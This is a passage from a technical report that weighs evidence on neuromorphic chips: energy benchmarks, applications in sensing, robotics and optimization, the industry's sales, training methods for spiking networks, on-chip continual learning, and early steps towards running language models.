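Speck's low power consumption suits cameras that must run for a long time on a small battery. A 0.7 watt-hour coin cell could power an idle Speck for more than two months, but only for about two days if the chip drew 15 milliwatts.

Low power use alone does not show that spikes are responsible for it. The SENECA experiment described earlier is a better test because it ran a spiking and a non-spiking network on the same chip. The spiking network used about a quarter less energy. Of the comparisons in this section, this one has the most closely matched baseline and found the smallest saving.

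Always-on audio gives a more typical result. In *Benchmarking Keyword Spotting Efficiency on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019), Peter Blouw and colleagues trained a small network to recognise a spoken phrase and ran it on five kinds of hardware, one input at a time. They subtracted the power that each device draws when idle:

| Hardware | Energy per inference, above idle |
|---|---|
| Nvidia Quadro K4000, a workstation GPU | 29.8 mJ |
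| Intel Xeon, a server CPU | 6.3 mJ |
| Nvidia Jetson TX1, a small GPU board | 5.6 mJ |
| Intel Movidius, a low-power AI accelerator | 1.5 mJ |
| Intel Loihi | 0.27 mJ |

Loihi used five to six times less energy than Movidius at about the same accuracy, which is a real gain. It used 110 times less than the GPU, but that comparison is less fair because the GPU was already six years old and nobody would put a workstation card in a voice-controlled device.

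But Movidius was built mainly for images. Some conventional chips are designed just for spotting keywords, and one that Weiwei Shan and colleagues presented in 2020 uses only 510 nanowatts. At ten inferences a second, Loihi would use 2.7 milliwatts above idle, more than 5,000 times as much. The ratio is rough because the two systems ran different networks on different words, but it is far too large for those differences to make Loihi the better choice. Loihi is a programmable research chip, and a specialised spiking chip can do much better. Innatera says its Pulsar chip classifies background sounds, a harder task than Shan's, on about 400 microwatts.

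Medical implants have similar needs. Hwang and colleagues summarise a workshop held by two American science agencies. They describe epilepsy implants whose batteries last four years but whose processors are so weak that they typically save only five minutes of data a day. A more efficient processor could analyse the signals continuously. One speaker, Elisa Donati, reported that neuromorphic systems for sensory feedback match the accuracy of deep learning with fewer parameters and less power. Another, Timothy Denison, said that neuromorphic devices still have to show advantages over classic digital signal processing and benefits on measures that matter to patients. Doctors in the United States rarely use neuromorphic devices for epilepsy.

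Denison's objection also applies to a widely reported result from November 2026. According to Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain’s Emotion Waves* (2026), a spiking design recognises emotions from electrical brain signals in 18 microseconds, using one-fortieth of the energy of standard neural networks. The speed has little practical value, since such recordings usually deliver a new sample only every few milliseconds. The energy saving could matter in a headset, but a small quantized network may use even less energy.

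### Moving robots and solving puzzles

A robot has to react to a stream of changing signals, often on battery power. In *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* (2024), Federico Paredes-Vallés and colleagues flew a drone with an event camera and a network on a Loihi chip. The vision part of the network, which had 28,800 neurons, estimated the drone's motion from the camera's events, and a further layer turned the estimates into commands for hovering, landing and moving sideways. The network ran 200 times a second and added only 7 to 12 milliwatts to the chip's power use.

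Loihi drew 940 milliwatts when idle. Each step of the network used 35 to 60 microjoules excluding idle power, or about 4,700 including it. The larger figure is the relevant one because a drone has to power the whole chip. Conventional AI boards for small robots draw roughly one to ten watts, so Loihi is competitive but not revolutionary. The drone's motors use far more power than Loihi or any of these boards.

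Ashish Rao Mangalore and colleagues (2024) report a larger advantage in *Neuromorphic quadratic programming for efficient and scalable model predictive control*. Many walking robots plan by repeatedly solving an optimization problem. The controller predicts how the robot will move over the next moments, finds the forces that minimise a quantity such as error plus effort, and applies the first of them. For the four-legged robot ANYmal, Loihi 2 solved these problems in under ten milliseconds. Its energy-delay product, the energy used multiplied by the time taken, was more than 100 times lower than that of conventional processors.

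A hundredfold improvement in the product of energy and time could mean only a tenfold reduction in each. OSQP was a sensible baseline because it is a respected solver and ran on both CPUs and GPUs. But it is a general-purpose tool, and existing solvers that exploit the step-by-step structure of control problems would be a harder test. Loihi 2 also benefits from a task that tolerates approximate answers, because the robot will solve the problem again a few milliseconds later.

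Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* gives a much larger figure for a motor-control chip, 10,000 times fewer calculations. But fewer calculations do not mean proportionally less energy, as the estimates for spiking transformers showed.

Spiking chips can solve puzzles with yes-or-no variables as well. In quadratic unconstrained binary optimization (QUBO), the aim is to choose values of 0 or 1 for the variables x that minimise

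Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ · xᵢ · xⱼ

where the numbers Qᵢⱼ say how much it costs to set variables i and j to 1 together. Scheduling and routing problems can take this form. On a neuromorphic chip, each variable becomes a neuron and each nonzero Qᵢⱼ a connection. When a variable flips, its neuron tells only the neurons connected to it, and they update their own costs. Random flips keep the network from settling too early on a poor answer.

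Alessandro Pierro and colleagues (2024) tested this method in *Solving QUBO on the Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Processor*. Loihi 2 found workable solutions in as little as a millisecond and used up to 37 times less energy than two conventional solvers on a CPU. A CPU is a weak baseline because it updates few variables at once, while GPUs and reconfigurable chips can also update many in parallel. The energy saving therefore shows that the method works, but not that a neuromorphic chip is the best hardware for it.

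### Solving equations

Physicists and engineers often have to calculate how heat, stress or an electric field spreads through an object. The finite element method divides the object into a mesh and turns the differential equation into a large set of linear equations,

A · x = b

where x holds the unknown values at the mesh points. Each point affects only its neighbours, so nearly all the entries of A are zero. Bradley Theilman and James Aimone of Sandia (2025), in *Solving sparse finite element problems on neuromorphic hardware*, gave each mesh point a small group of spiking neurons and used the entries of A to set the connections between groups. In essence, the network keeps changing x in proportion to the remaining error, b − A · x, until the error is close to zero.

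Theilman and Aimone solved the Poisson equation, which describes fields and steady heat flow, on Loihi 2 with useful accuracy. Adding cores shortened the calculation almost in proportion, which is hard to achieve on a conventional supercomputer because its processors spend more time exchanging data as their number grows. This scaling is promising, but a slow method can also scale well, so to show an advantage the network would have to beat a tuned conventional solver of the same equations at the same accuracy.

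The case for the phase-change chip from Peking University, described in the previous section, is stronger because the chip was also faster than chips specialised for the same kind of calculation. However, it does not use spikes, so its success is little evidence about machines like Loihi 2.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Neuromorphic computing for nuclear deterrence solutions* lists optimization, simulations of random movement and the emulation of quantum systems among the "unexplored potential applications" of SpiNNaker2 in science. Sandia bought the machine partly to find out what it can do in these areas.

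### NeuroBench and the problem of baselines

Company figures are even harder to judge than the academic ones. According to New Electronics' *Intel builds world’s largest neuromorphic system*, Loihi-based systems can use 100 times less energy than conventional CPUs and GPUs and run up to 50 times faster. Hala Point is also said to reach 15 trillion operations a second per watt without batching, more than three times the rated peak of Nvidia's B200. But according to the same passage, the network has up to ten times fewer connections than a dense one. If the 15 trillion includes operations the machine skips, as the wording suggests, the machine performs at most 1.5 trillion. Skipping operations is a real saving, but Hala Point should be compared with a conventional chip running the same thinned-out network.

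NeuroBench, the field's main attempt at a common benchmark, has separate tracks for algorithms and complete systems. Jason Yik, Vijay Janapa Reddi and a large group of colleagues from universities and companies described it in *The NeuroBench framework for benchmarking neuromorphic computing algorithms and systems* (2025).

The algorithm track tests networks on any computer. Its tasks include learning new spoken words from a few examples, finding objects in event-camera video, and predicting a monkey's movements from its brain signals. For each network, NeuroBench records the accuracy, the memory needed, the sparsity and the number of synaptic operations. It counts multiply-accumulates separately from plain additions and leaves out operations on zeros, so a quantized network's silent units also lower its count. This method avoids one of the worst faults of the usual estimates. The count still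 measures work rather than energy, so a network with a good score may do badly on a chip that uses a lot of energy to move a spike.

The system track measures time and energy on real hardware, and its first tasks are classifying everyday sounds and solving QUBO problems. These results are much more useful for deciding what to buy, but only if makers of good conventional chips take part. MLCommons, which Reddi helped found, already runs standard tests for conventional AI hardware, including keyword spotting on microcontrollers. A neuromorphic chip that won there would have beaten the devices it is meant to replace. Reddi is also helping with benchmarks for THOR, a project at the University of Texas at San Antonio that received one of the SpiNNaker2 systems, according to SpiNNcloud.

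### What the successful tasks have in common

A microphone or a drone's camera supplies one input at a time, so a GPU cannot spread the energy of fetching each weight over many inputs. The signals are often sparse in time, so an event-driven chip can do almost nothing while it waits. The networks are small enough to fit in memory beside the circuits that use them. The device runs on a battery or inside a body, where saving a few milliwatts justifies adopting an unfamiliar chip.

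Microcontrollers also work well for small networks under tight power limits, because they can keep a small network in their own memory and sleep between inputs. Comparing an event-driven chip with a GPU therefore tends to exaggerate the benefit of spikes. The chip's distinctive advantage comes from sparse input. Optimization fits this pattern less well because its sparsity comes from the problem, in which each variable affects only a few others, rather than from a sensor.

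*WRC2026* (魏, 2026) reports a similar division at a robotics conference in August 2026, where speakers expected neuromorphic chips to enter robots through sensing and simple control, while conventional chips continued to handle slower, complex reasoning. Li Zhaoshi of the chipmaker MetaX gave touch as an example, because a touch sensor's signal doesn't change most of the time, yet ordinary digital processing keeps running.

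### An industry that sells sparsity

Intel's neuromorphic programme is still mainly research. Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing* describes the Loihi 2 chip and Kapoho Point, a board of eight Loihi 2 chips. Intel says the board can handle AI models with up to a billion parameters or optimization problems with up to eight million variables. The programme's research community had nearly 150 members by Intel's count when Loihi 2 launched in 2021, and more than 200 by 2024, when Intel spoke of moving from prototypes to commercial products "over the coming years". Peddie reports a schedule under which the brain-like chip that Intel's chief executive wants would arrive between 2036 and 2041.

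SpiNNcloud has gone further in selling large machines. The company grew out of TU Dresden in 2021 and changed its name to Sparxity in October 2026, when it also announced a sale to the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Sparxity (2026) says it aims to "only compute what matters". The Jülich system has 656,640 processors, according to *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026). That works out at 4,320 chips, about an eighth as many as in Dresden. A year earlier, Leipzig University had ordered a machine of about the same size for drug discovery, according to SpiNNcloud (2025).

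In November Sparxity (2026) reported that it had raised $90 million in total, from investors including the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and the venture arm of Lockheed Martin. *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives more company figures: over 70,000 chips made, 12 racks installed, more than 30 customers, and revenue that quadrupled between 2024 and 2025. The company also says its systems run some calculations 10 times faster and do certain machine-learning work with 18 times less energy. These results are for selected tasks where the machine does well, and they don't show what a typical buyer would gain.

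The new name reflects a change in what the company is selling. Many AI models now use only part of their network for each input, and Sparxity wants to build chips that skip the rest. Its target is to get answers up to 44 times faster from very sparse models. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes its planned chip, SpiNNext, as hardware for generative AI that supports this kind of sparsity directly. The company is betting on sparsity, the part of the neuromorphic idea that ordinary networks can also use. In November it signed a letter of intent, which is not an order, to bring its technology into the data centres of T-Systems, part of Deutsche Telekom.

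Speck, Akida and Pulsar are small chips sold for use in sensors and other devices. Electronic Design's *Is Neuromorphic Computing the Way for AI?* (2026), an interview with Innatera's Sumeet Kumar, presents spiking processors as a way to get real-time intelligence at very low power, a much narrower goal than replacing GPUs.

Neuromorphic chip sales appear to be far below forecast. Kudithipudi and colleagues cite a prediction that the market would reach $556.6 million by 2026. Most of the companies are private, so nobody can reliably total their sales. But BrainChip, which must publish its accounts because it is listed in Australia, reported only about $0.4 million in revenue for 2024. Sparxity's sale to Jülich was worth several million dollars. At $5 million per sale, the industry would need more than 100 such sales in a year to meet the forecast.

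Kudithipudi and colleagues also expected systems with more than 10 billion neurons to be available by 2026. SpiNNcloud did offer one, with room for at least 10.5 billion neurons by the company's own figures. At 1,000 neurons per processor, it would need about 69,000 chips, nearly as many as the company says it has ever made.

Software is one reason for the slow uptake. Yang Yuxin of the chipmaker Black Sesame told the August conference that most AI software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so any other chip needs its own tools before customers can easily use it. He expected neuromorphic chips to reach acceptable performance and cost in three to five years, but full commercial use to take five to eight because the software would mature more slowly.

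## Can spiking networks learn as well as ordinary ones?

Engineers trained most of the networks in the previous section on conventional computers and then loaded the weights onto a neuromorphic chip. Spiking networks made this way now come within about a percentage point of ordinary ones at recognising images, but networks that learn by rules a neuromorphic chip could run on its own are much further behind on hard tasks. The claim that brain-like hardware will bring general AI sooner depends mostly on those rules.

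### A slope of zero

Ordinary networks learn by gradient descent. For each weight, the training program works out how much the error would change if the weight rose very slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation calculates these effects for all the weights at once by multiplying slopes together, from the output back through the layers. One of these slopes is how fast each unit's output changes with its state.

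In a spiking neuron, that slope is almost always zero. The example neuron in the first section had a threshold of 1. At step 3 its state reached 0.8, so it stayed silent. If the weight of input B had been 0.61 instead of 0.6, the state would have been 0.81, still too low to fire. The error is the same either way, so gradient descent leaves the weight unchanged. Raising the weight to 0.8 would have made the neuron fire, but the slope only reflects the effect of tiny changes. Exactly at the threshold, where the output jumps from 0 to 1, the slope is undefined.

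### Borrowing a slope

The most widely used answer is the surrogate gradient. The network still sends real spikes, but when the training program calculates slopes, it uses the slope of a smoother function instead. One common choice, given in *Astrocyte-gated multi-timescale plasticity for online continual learning in deep spiking neural networks*, is a triangle centred on the threshold:

ψ(u) = γ · max(0, 1 − |u − θ| / δ)

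Here u is the neuron's state, θ is the threshold, γ is the height of the triangle, and δ is the distance from the threshold at which the triangle reaches zero.

Suppose the neuron should have fired at step 3, and let γ = 1 and δ = 0.5. The borrowed slope at u = 0.8 is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. If the error is half the squared difference between the output and the target, its slope with respect to the output is 0 − 1 = −1. Input B spiked at step 3, so the slope for its weight is −1 × 0.6 = −0.6. Input A spiked at step 1, and the leak has halved its effect twice, so the slope for its weight is a quarter as large, −0.15. With a learning rate of 0.5, B's weight rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and A's from 0.8 to 0.875. If the same spikes arrive again, the state at step 3 is 0.25 × 0.875 + 0.9 ≈ 1.12, and the neuron fires.

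The borrowed slope doesn't have to be accurate. Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues (2026) report in *NeuroTrain*, a survey of training methods, that the shape of the function often matters little, though its scale can determine whether training is stable. A neuron still gets no signal if its state is far below the threshold. In the example, a state of 0.4 would have given a slope of zero.

The main drawback is how much memory training takes. To work out how earlier spikes contributed to the error, the program treats every time step as an extra layer and works backwards through all of them, a method called backpropagation through time. It has to store the state of every neuron at every step until the backward pass. For a spiking transformer with 14 million neurons, four time steps and a batch of 128 images, storing just one 32-bit state per neuron per step takes 29 gigabytes. *Scaling Spike-driven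 Transformer with Efficient Spike Firing Approximation Training* (Yao, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which a spiking network with 10 time steps took about 20 times as much memory to train as the ordinary version.

Yao and colleagues avoid most of this by training without time steps. During training, each unit outputs a whole number between 0 and a maximum D. When the network is in use, the unit sends that many spikes over D steps. The two forms are mathematically equivalent. Training on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, ran about nine times faster on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. But a network whose units output small whole numbers is a quantized ordinary network, and this one produces spikes only after it has finished learning.

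Accuracy on ImageNet has risen quickly. *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026) traces it from 74.81% for Spikformer, an early spiking transformer, to above 80% for recent designs. The cleanest comparison at equal size is from the beginning of that period. In *Spikformer* (2022), a spiking and an ordinary transformer with 9.32 million weights each scored 95.19% and 96.73% on CIFAR-10, and 77.86% and 81.02% on CIFAR-100. For newer models on ImageNet, the closest matches in size are as follows, with figures from Yao and colleagues and from *SAFformer* (2026):

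| Spiking network | Weights | Accuracy | Ordinary network | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-SpikeFormer | 19 million | 79.8% | DeiT-S | 22 million | 79.8% |
| SAFformer | 26.6 million | 80.4% | Swin-T | 29 million | 81.3% |
| E-SpikeFormer | 83 million | 84.0% | CAFormer-M36 | 56 million | 85.2% |

The largest E-SpikeFormer, with 173 million weights, reached 86.2% on enlarged images. The gap between spiking and ordinary networks is small, but the table somewhat understates it, because the ordinary networks are several years old and Yao and colleagues' training method includes distillation, in which a network learns partly by imitating another network's answers. Recent improvements are modest. *Rethinking Attention Locality in Spiking Transformers* (2026) reports gains of 0.5 to 1 point over three leading designs.

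Shen and colleagues, whose benchmark supplied some of the earlier energy estimates, also tested what spiking transformers learn. They froze the weights that control attention at random values. Spikformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 95.1% to 95.0%, while an ordinary transformer lost 2.4 points. When they cut the convolutional layers that first process the image from four to one, Spikformer's accuracy fell to 78.2%. The ordinary transformer had no such layers, so the comparison is not quite fair. Still, the spiking networks seem to get most of their accuracy from convolution, an older technique, and little from attention, which large language models depend on.

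Spiking networks also make less use of time than their design would suggest. When Shen and colleagues fed in CIFAR-10 images as sequences, the best spiking transformer scored 85.61%, and an ordinary one with the same kind of convolutional layers scored 85.62%. A tie is respectable, but a unit with a memory of earlier inputs should have had an advantage on this kind of test.

### Translating a finished network

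Conversion avoids the zero-slope problem by training an ordinary network and then turning it into a spiking one. The ordinary network's units usually output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers replace each unit with a spiking neuron that has no leak and subtracts the threshold from its voltage when it fires. They then rescale the weights and thresholds so that every neuron fires at a sensible rate.

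The method works because the neuron's firing rate approximates the original unit's output. If that output is 0.37 and the threshold is 1, the neuron gains 0.37 at each step. After 5 steps it has collected 1.85 and fired once, a rate of 0.2. After 50 steps it has collected 18.5 and fired 18 times, a rate of 0.36. The error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps. Starting the neuron at half its threshold helps a lot. It then fires twice in the first 5 steps, a rate of 0.4, which is only 0.03 too high.

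Two other errors add to this one. A neuron can't fire more than once per step, so it cuts off large values, and spikes that arrive unevenly can make a neuron in the next layer fire too early or too often. Early conversions therefore needed time windows of up to about 2,500 steps for deep networks on ImageNet, according to Caviglia and colleagues. Researchers later brought this down to four steps by training the original network with outputs already rounded to the values its spiking version could represent.

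Recent methods for converting ordinary networks to spiking ones lose almost no accuracy. *Temporal Predictive Coding for Training-Free ANN-to-SNN Conversion* (2026) lists a converted image-recognition network with 1.07 billion weights that scores 89.40% on ImageNet in eight time steps, compared with 89.62% for the original network, which uses the same weights. An older conversion in the same list lost 4.9 points with 32 steps and 0.8 with 256.

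*One-Timestep is Enough* (2025) reports 88.8% in a single step. Methods this fast give each neuron several thresholds and let it send one of several levels. As with graded spikes, this makes the network similar to an ordinary quantized one. Some conversions also leave part of the network unconverted. By default, *A New Perspective on ANN-to-SNN Conversion* (2026) keeps the queries, one of the three sets of values used in attention, as ordinary numbers to preserve accuracy.

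Conversion also takes little data and computing power once the original network exists. Correction methods often need only about 128 sample images, and *Training-Free ANN-to-SNN Conversion for High-Performance Spiking Transformer* (2025) reports 85.31% accuracy on ImageNet without any retraining, using a consumer GPU. But the original network must first be trained on conventional accelerators. Caviglia and colleagues add that a converted network has never learned to use spike timing, tends to do worse on event-camera signals, and cannot keep learning on the device.

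### Rules that stay at the synapse

A chip that learns by itself has to rely on signals available at each connection, because backpropagation through time would take too much communication and memory.

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity needs only the times of two spikes. If the receiving neuron fires Δt after the input spike, the weight changes by

Δw = A₊ · e^(−Δt/τ) if Δt is positive

Δw = −A₋ · e^(−|Δt|/τ) if Δt is negative

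where A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change and τ is often about 20 milliseconds. An input that spikes 10 milliseconds before the neuron fires is strengthened by 0.61 A₊. One that spikes 10 milliseconds too late is weakened by 0.61 A₋.

This takes very little memory and needs no labels. Peter Diehl and Matthew Cook used it in 2015 to train a network that recognised handwritten digits in the MNIST test with 95% accuracy. A later network with several layers reached 98.4%, but it relied on an ordinary classifier to interpret what it had learned. Ordinary networks score above 99.5% on this test, which researchers have long considered easy.

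The rule fails on harder tasks because it strengthens inputs that predict a spike, whether or not the spike was useful. A neuron in an early layer gets no signal that the network's final answer was wrong. Caviglia and colleagues report that networks trained this way work well only up to about five layers and are far less accurate on CIFAR-10 than networks trained with surrogate gradients.

The rule called e-prop adds the missing information. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, proved that the exact slope for each weight is a sum of products of two terms, one of which the synapse can calculate by itself as time goes on. The rule is

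Δwⱼᵢ = −η · Σₜ Lⱼ(t) · eⱼᵢ(t)

where η is the learning rate. The eligibility trace eⱼᵢ is a fading record of how much input i has recently pushed neuron j towards firing. The learning signal Lⱼ tells neuron j how wrong the network's outputs are at this moment:

Lⱼ(t) = Σₖ Bⱼₖ · (yₖ(t) − yₖ*(t))

Here yₖ is output k, yₖ* is its target, and Bⱼₖ sets how strongly that output's error affects neuron j.

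In the worked example, the trace at step 3 is the borrowed slope of 0.6 multiplied by what remains of each input, which gives 0.6 for B and 0.15 for A. The learning signal is −1, so the weights change exactly as they did before, but without revisiting earlier steps. The two methods give different results when neurons influence one another through loops, because e-prop leaves out a spike's later effect on the error through other neurons.

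This approximation works well on small problems. Bellec and colleagues trained networks of 800 to 2,400 neurons to recognise speech sounds. Their accuracy was close to that of networks trained with backpropagation through time, and fairly close to that of LSTMs, a standard type of ordinary network with memory. In another task, a simulated rodent had to count signs on its left and right and then turn towards the side with more. The signs appeared in the first 1,050 milliseconds, but the learning signal was zero until the last 150 milliseconds of a 2,250-millisecond trial. The network learned the task because some of its neurons raised their thresholds after firing and lowered them slowly, which made the traces last longer. Networks with a few hundred such recurrent neurons also learned two Atari games from rewards.

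Bellec and colleagues report that the method failed on the sign-counting task when they put extra layers between the recurrent network and its outputs. They also expect the version with random feedback weights to fall short of backpropagation on difficult image recognition, as similar methods do in deep ordinary networks. This is a serious limitation because large modern networks have many layers.

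E-prop also doesn't always save memory. Backpropagation through time stores a state for every neuron at every step, while e-prop with such adaptive neurons stores a trace for every synapse. If each neuron has 1,000 inputs, e-prop needs less memory only when the sequence is longer than about 1,000 steps. It therefore suits a device that processes audio all day much better than a network that processes an image for four steps.

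Newer rules are designed to work without the broadcast error as well. Some attach a small classifier to each layer and train the layer on that classifier's errors, but early layers may then learn features that are useless to later ones. Caviglia and colleagues list more than ten supervised rules that are local in both time and space, and find that only a few have worked in deep convolutional networks. Their survey repeatedly shows a trade-off, with methods closer to backpropagation being more accurate than those closer to the hardware.

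### GPUs do the training

Researchers trained the leading spiking models in this section on conventional accelerators. Conversion requires such hardware by definition, and surrogate-gradient training nearly always uses it. Even Caviglia and colleagues' benchmark of learning rules, including those meant for neuromorphic chips, took about 850 GPU hours.

The largest spiking models also start from ordinary networks. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing language model in under 7,000 hours of A100 time, and Xu and colleagues made spike-driven versions of language models without training a spiking network. Pan and colleagues write that conventional spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale training because each step depends on the one before, while GPUs are fastest when they work in parallel.

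A neuromorphic chip can therefore run a capable network that it could not have trained. This is a serious problem for the enabling claim but does not affect the efficiency claim.

### Why networks forget

When advocates talk about learning, they usually mean continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from experience without losing earlier skills. Ordinary networks do this badly. A network that learns one task and then trains only on a second often loses its ability to do the first, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

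A network with two weights shows how learning a second task can damage performance on the first. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A it should output 1 when both inputs are 1, and it learns w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. In task B it should output 0 when only the first input is 1. Training on B alone lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ unchanged, so the output for task A falls to 0.5. Setting w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 1 would solve both tasks, but training on B alone doesn't raise w₂ because errors on task A no longer count towards the loss.

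Replay, which mixes old examples in with new ones, would have led the network to the right weights. But replay needs memory to store the old examples and energy to process them again. A small device may have little of either, which is why on-chip learning is attractive for robots and wearable sensors.

### What chips have learned by themselves

Intel built a programmable learning engine into every core of its first Loihi chip, introduced in 2018, according to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024). Experiments with on-chip learning since then have been small.

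In 2020 Nabil Imam and Thomas Cleland reported that a network on Loihi had learned to identify ten gases from the readings of 72 chemical sensors after training on one sample of each gas. Nik Dennler, André van Schaik and Michael Schmuker later repeated parts of the study and found that the network had trouble recognising the same gas in a new recording. A simple lookup table did the original task at least as well. Other groups taught Loihi to recognise hand gestures and objects from a few examples.

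E-prop has also run at least partly in hardware. *SENECA* describes how its designers calculated eligibility traces on their chip. In *Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn*, a spiking network used a variant of e-prop to learn robot arm movements from a single example. It could do so only because earlier training on related movements had prepared it to learn quickly.

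*Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (Hajizada, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports the best experiment so far. Half of the group work at Intel, but their test design is unusually fair. A network processed videos of 40 kinds of object, one frame at a time and each frame only once. It had to name the object in each frame before learning the right answer.

An ordinary network, pretrained and frozen, first turned each frame into 1,280 numbers on a GPU. The chip compared these with stored examples called prototypes, each held in the input weights of one neuron. The neuron with the closest match fired first and silenced the others. If no neuron fired within a set time, or if the answer was wrong, an unused neuron stored the new frame as another prototype. Old prototypes did not change, so adding new ones caused little forgetting.

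Hajizada and colleagues ran several methods on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. One was the non-spiking version of their own method. SLDA is a statistical method that also tracks how the 1,280 numbers vary together. Energy is per frame, includes idle power and leaves out the frozen network:

| Method and hardware | Accuracy after 1 video per object | After 25 videos | Energy |
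|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, spiking, Loihi 2 | 55.4% | 90.0% | 0.05 mJ |
| Prototypes, non-spiking, Orin CPU | 57.0% | 93.0% | 3.52 mJ |
| Replay, Orin GPU | 55.1% | 90.8% | 17.04 mJ |
| SLDA, Orin GPU | 54.8% | 96.2% | 20.17 mJ |

Loihi 2 forgot little of what it had learned. Its accuracy on an object ended, on average, 13 percentage points below its best, compared with 65 points for a network that simply kept training on new data as it arrived.

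Running nearly the same method, Loihi 2 used 70 times less energy than the Orin's CPU and 183 times less than its GPU, even though Loihi 2 did about six times as many operations. When a GPU processes one frame at a time, it spends most of its time launching the work rather than doing it.

In a complete system, most of this saving disappears. Even after quantization, the frozen network uses 6.7 millijoules per frame above idle on the Orin's GPU, and prototype learning on the same GPU adds 1.15 millijoules. Moving the learning to Loihi 2 would cut the total by about 15% if sending data between the chips used no energy. The saving would be larger if the frozen network also ran on a more efficient chip.

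The design also scales poorly because every prototype neuron must be able to silence every other. With 300 prototypes, this takes about 90,000 connections; with 10,000, it would take 100 million, close to the chip's total of 120 million. Hajizada and colleagues propose routing these signals through a single hub neuron, which would solve this problem. They do not yet have a comparable solution for new surroundings that require the frozen network itself to change.

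### How conventional systems adapt

Conventional AI systems mostly don't change their weights during use. A language model can still learn a new task from instructions and examples in its context, the text it is processing. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the model keeps what it learned in training. But what it learns from the context lasts only while the text stays there, and a long context adds to the memory traffic for every new token.

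To keep information for longer, developers give a model an external memory, such as a set of notes or documents it can search. Loihi 2 used a similar method in the object test. Both systems store new items separately and look for the best match later, which protects old knowledge but doesn't improve the system's underlying skills.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, but developers can limit forgetting by mixing in old data or by training a small set of added weights and leaving the originals alone. They can also test the result before anyone uses it and then copy it to every machine. If a thousand robots each learned on their own chips, they would end up with a thousand different sets of weights, and it is much less clear how to check those weights or combine what the robots had learned.

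None of these methods fully replaces continual learning. A person who spends a year in a job improves in ways that notes do not capture. Current systems do this poorly, so if general AI needs that ability, the existing methods are not enough.

### Hardware or algorithm?

The evidence suggests that the ability to learn continually comes from the algorithm rather than the neuromorphic hardware. In Hajizada and colleagues' test, the non-spiking version of the method was just as able to learn continually on an ordinary CPU, and it was more accurate. The neuromorphic hardware made the learning more efficient but did not make a new kind of learning possible. Programmable on-chip learning has been available for eight years and has so far produced learners that handle dozens of categories on top of a network trained elsewhere.

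If a local learning rule worked at scale, researchers could demonstrate it on GPUs first, as they already do with every other rule, although it would run inefficiently there. So far, no local rule has come close to backpropagation on large language or image models, even in simulation.

Researchers tend to develop methods that run well on the machines they have, so those using GPUs may have neglected methods that learn one example at a time. Better hardware could then lead to better algorithms, much as GPUs did for deep learning. But in the one direct comparison, conventional hardware had only a small speed disadvantage. Loihi 2 finished each learning step 4.2 times faster than the GPU and only 1.6 times faster than the CPU. A researcher can wait four times as long for an experiment, and the much larger difference in energy use matters more for battery-powered devices than for laboratory research.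 The speed disadvantage might grow with larger networks, but nobody has yet built an on-chip learner large enough to measure it.

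## Can large language models run on neuromorphic chips?

Small language models already run on neuromorphic chips. In the best measured case, 24 Loihi 2 chips generated text with a 370-million-parameter model, using a little over half as much energy per token as similar-sized transformers on a small GPU board. But the model's design avoids what such chips do worst, and the energy advantage disappears against a better conventional baseline.

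### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the prompt, whose tokens it can process in parallel because they are all available from the start. In decode, or generation, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it.

Prefill and decode use memory very differently. Suppose a GPU keeps 8 billion 8-bit weights in external memory. Fetching all of them once takes about 0.22 joules, at the 3.44 pJ per bit given earlier for HBM3e. In prefill, the GPU can apply each fetched weight to a thousand prompt tokens, so fetching takes only 0.22 millijoules per token. In decode, it has to fetch every weight again for each new token, so with one user each token takes the full 0.22 joules. Operators reduce this by processing requests in batches that share each fetch. A batch of 16 would reduce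 the energy to about 14 millijoules per token.

A figure for energy per token means little without the batch size and the lengths of the prompt and answer. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs. They split the energy of a request into a fixed part, F, for reading the prompt and setting up generation, and an amount, e, for each token of output. An answer of N tokens uses F + N · e in total, or F/N + e per token, so a longer answer looks more efficient per token even though it uses more energy.

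A neuromorphic chip stores a model's weights beside its arithmetic circuits, so it could save the most energy during single-user decode, where a GPU wastes the most. Nearly all the experiments below test that case.

### Why attention is a poor fit

With standard attention, the KV cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, but a neuromorphic core has a small, fixed memory. The core also works best when it multiplies incoming signals by weights that don't change, whereas attention multiplies two sets of numbers that both change as the model runs.

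Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a table S of fixed size. For each token, the model adds the product of that token's key k and value v to the table, then reads the table with a query q:

S(t) = S(t−1) + k(t)ᵀ · v(t)

o(t) = q(t) · S(t)

For example, suppose a table has two rows. A first token with key (1, 0) and value (3, 5) fills the top row, and a query of (1, 0) returns (3, 5). A second token with key (0, 1) fills the bottom row and leaves the top one unchanged. A third token with key (1, 0) and value (4, 1) is added to the top row, which becomes (7, 6), and no query can now recover (3, 5). Real tables have many more rows, and most models let old entries fade, but the capacity is still fixed. Linear attention therefore saves memory but loses some exact recall of long texts.

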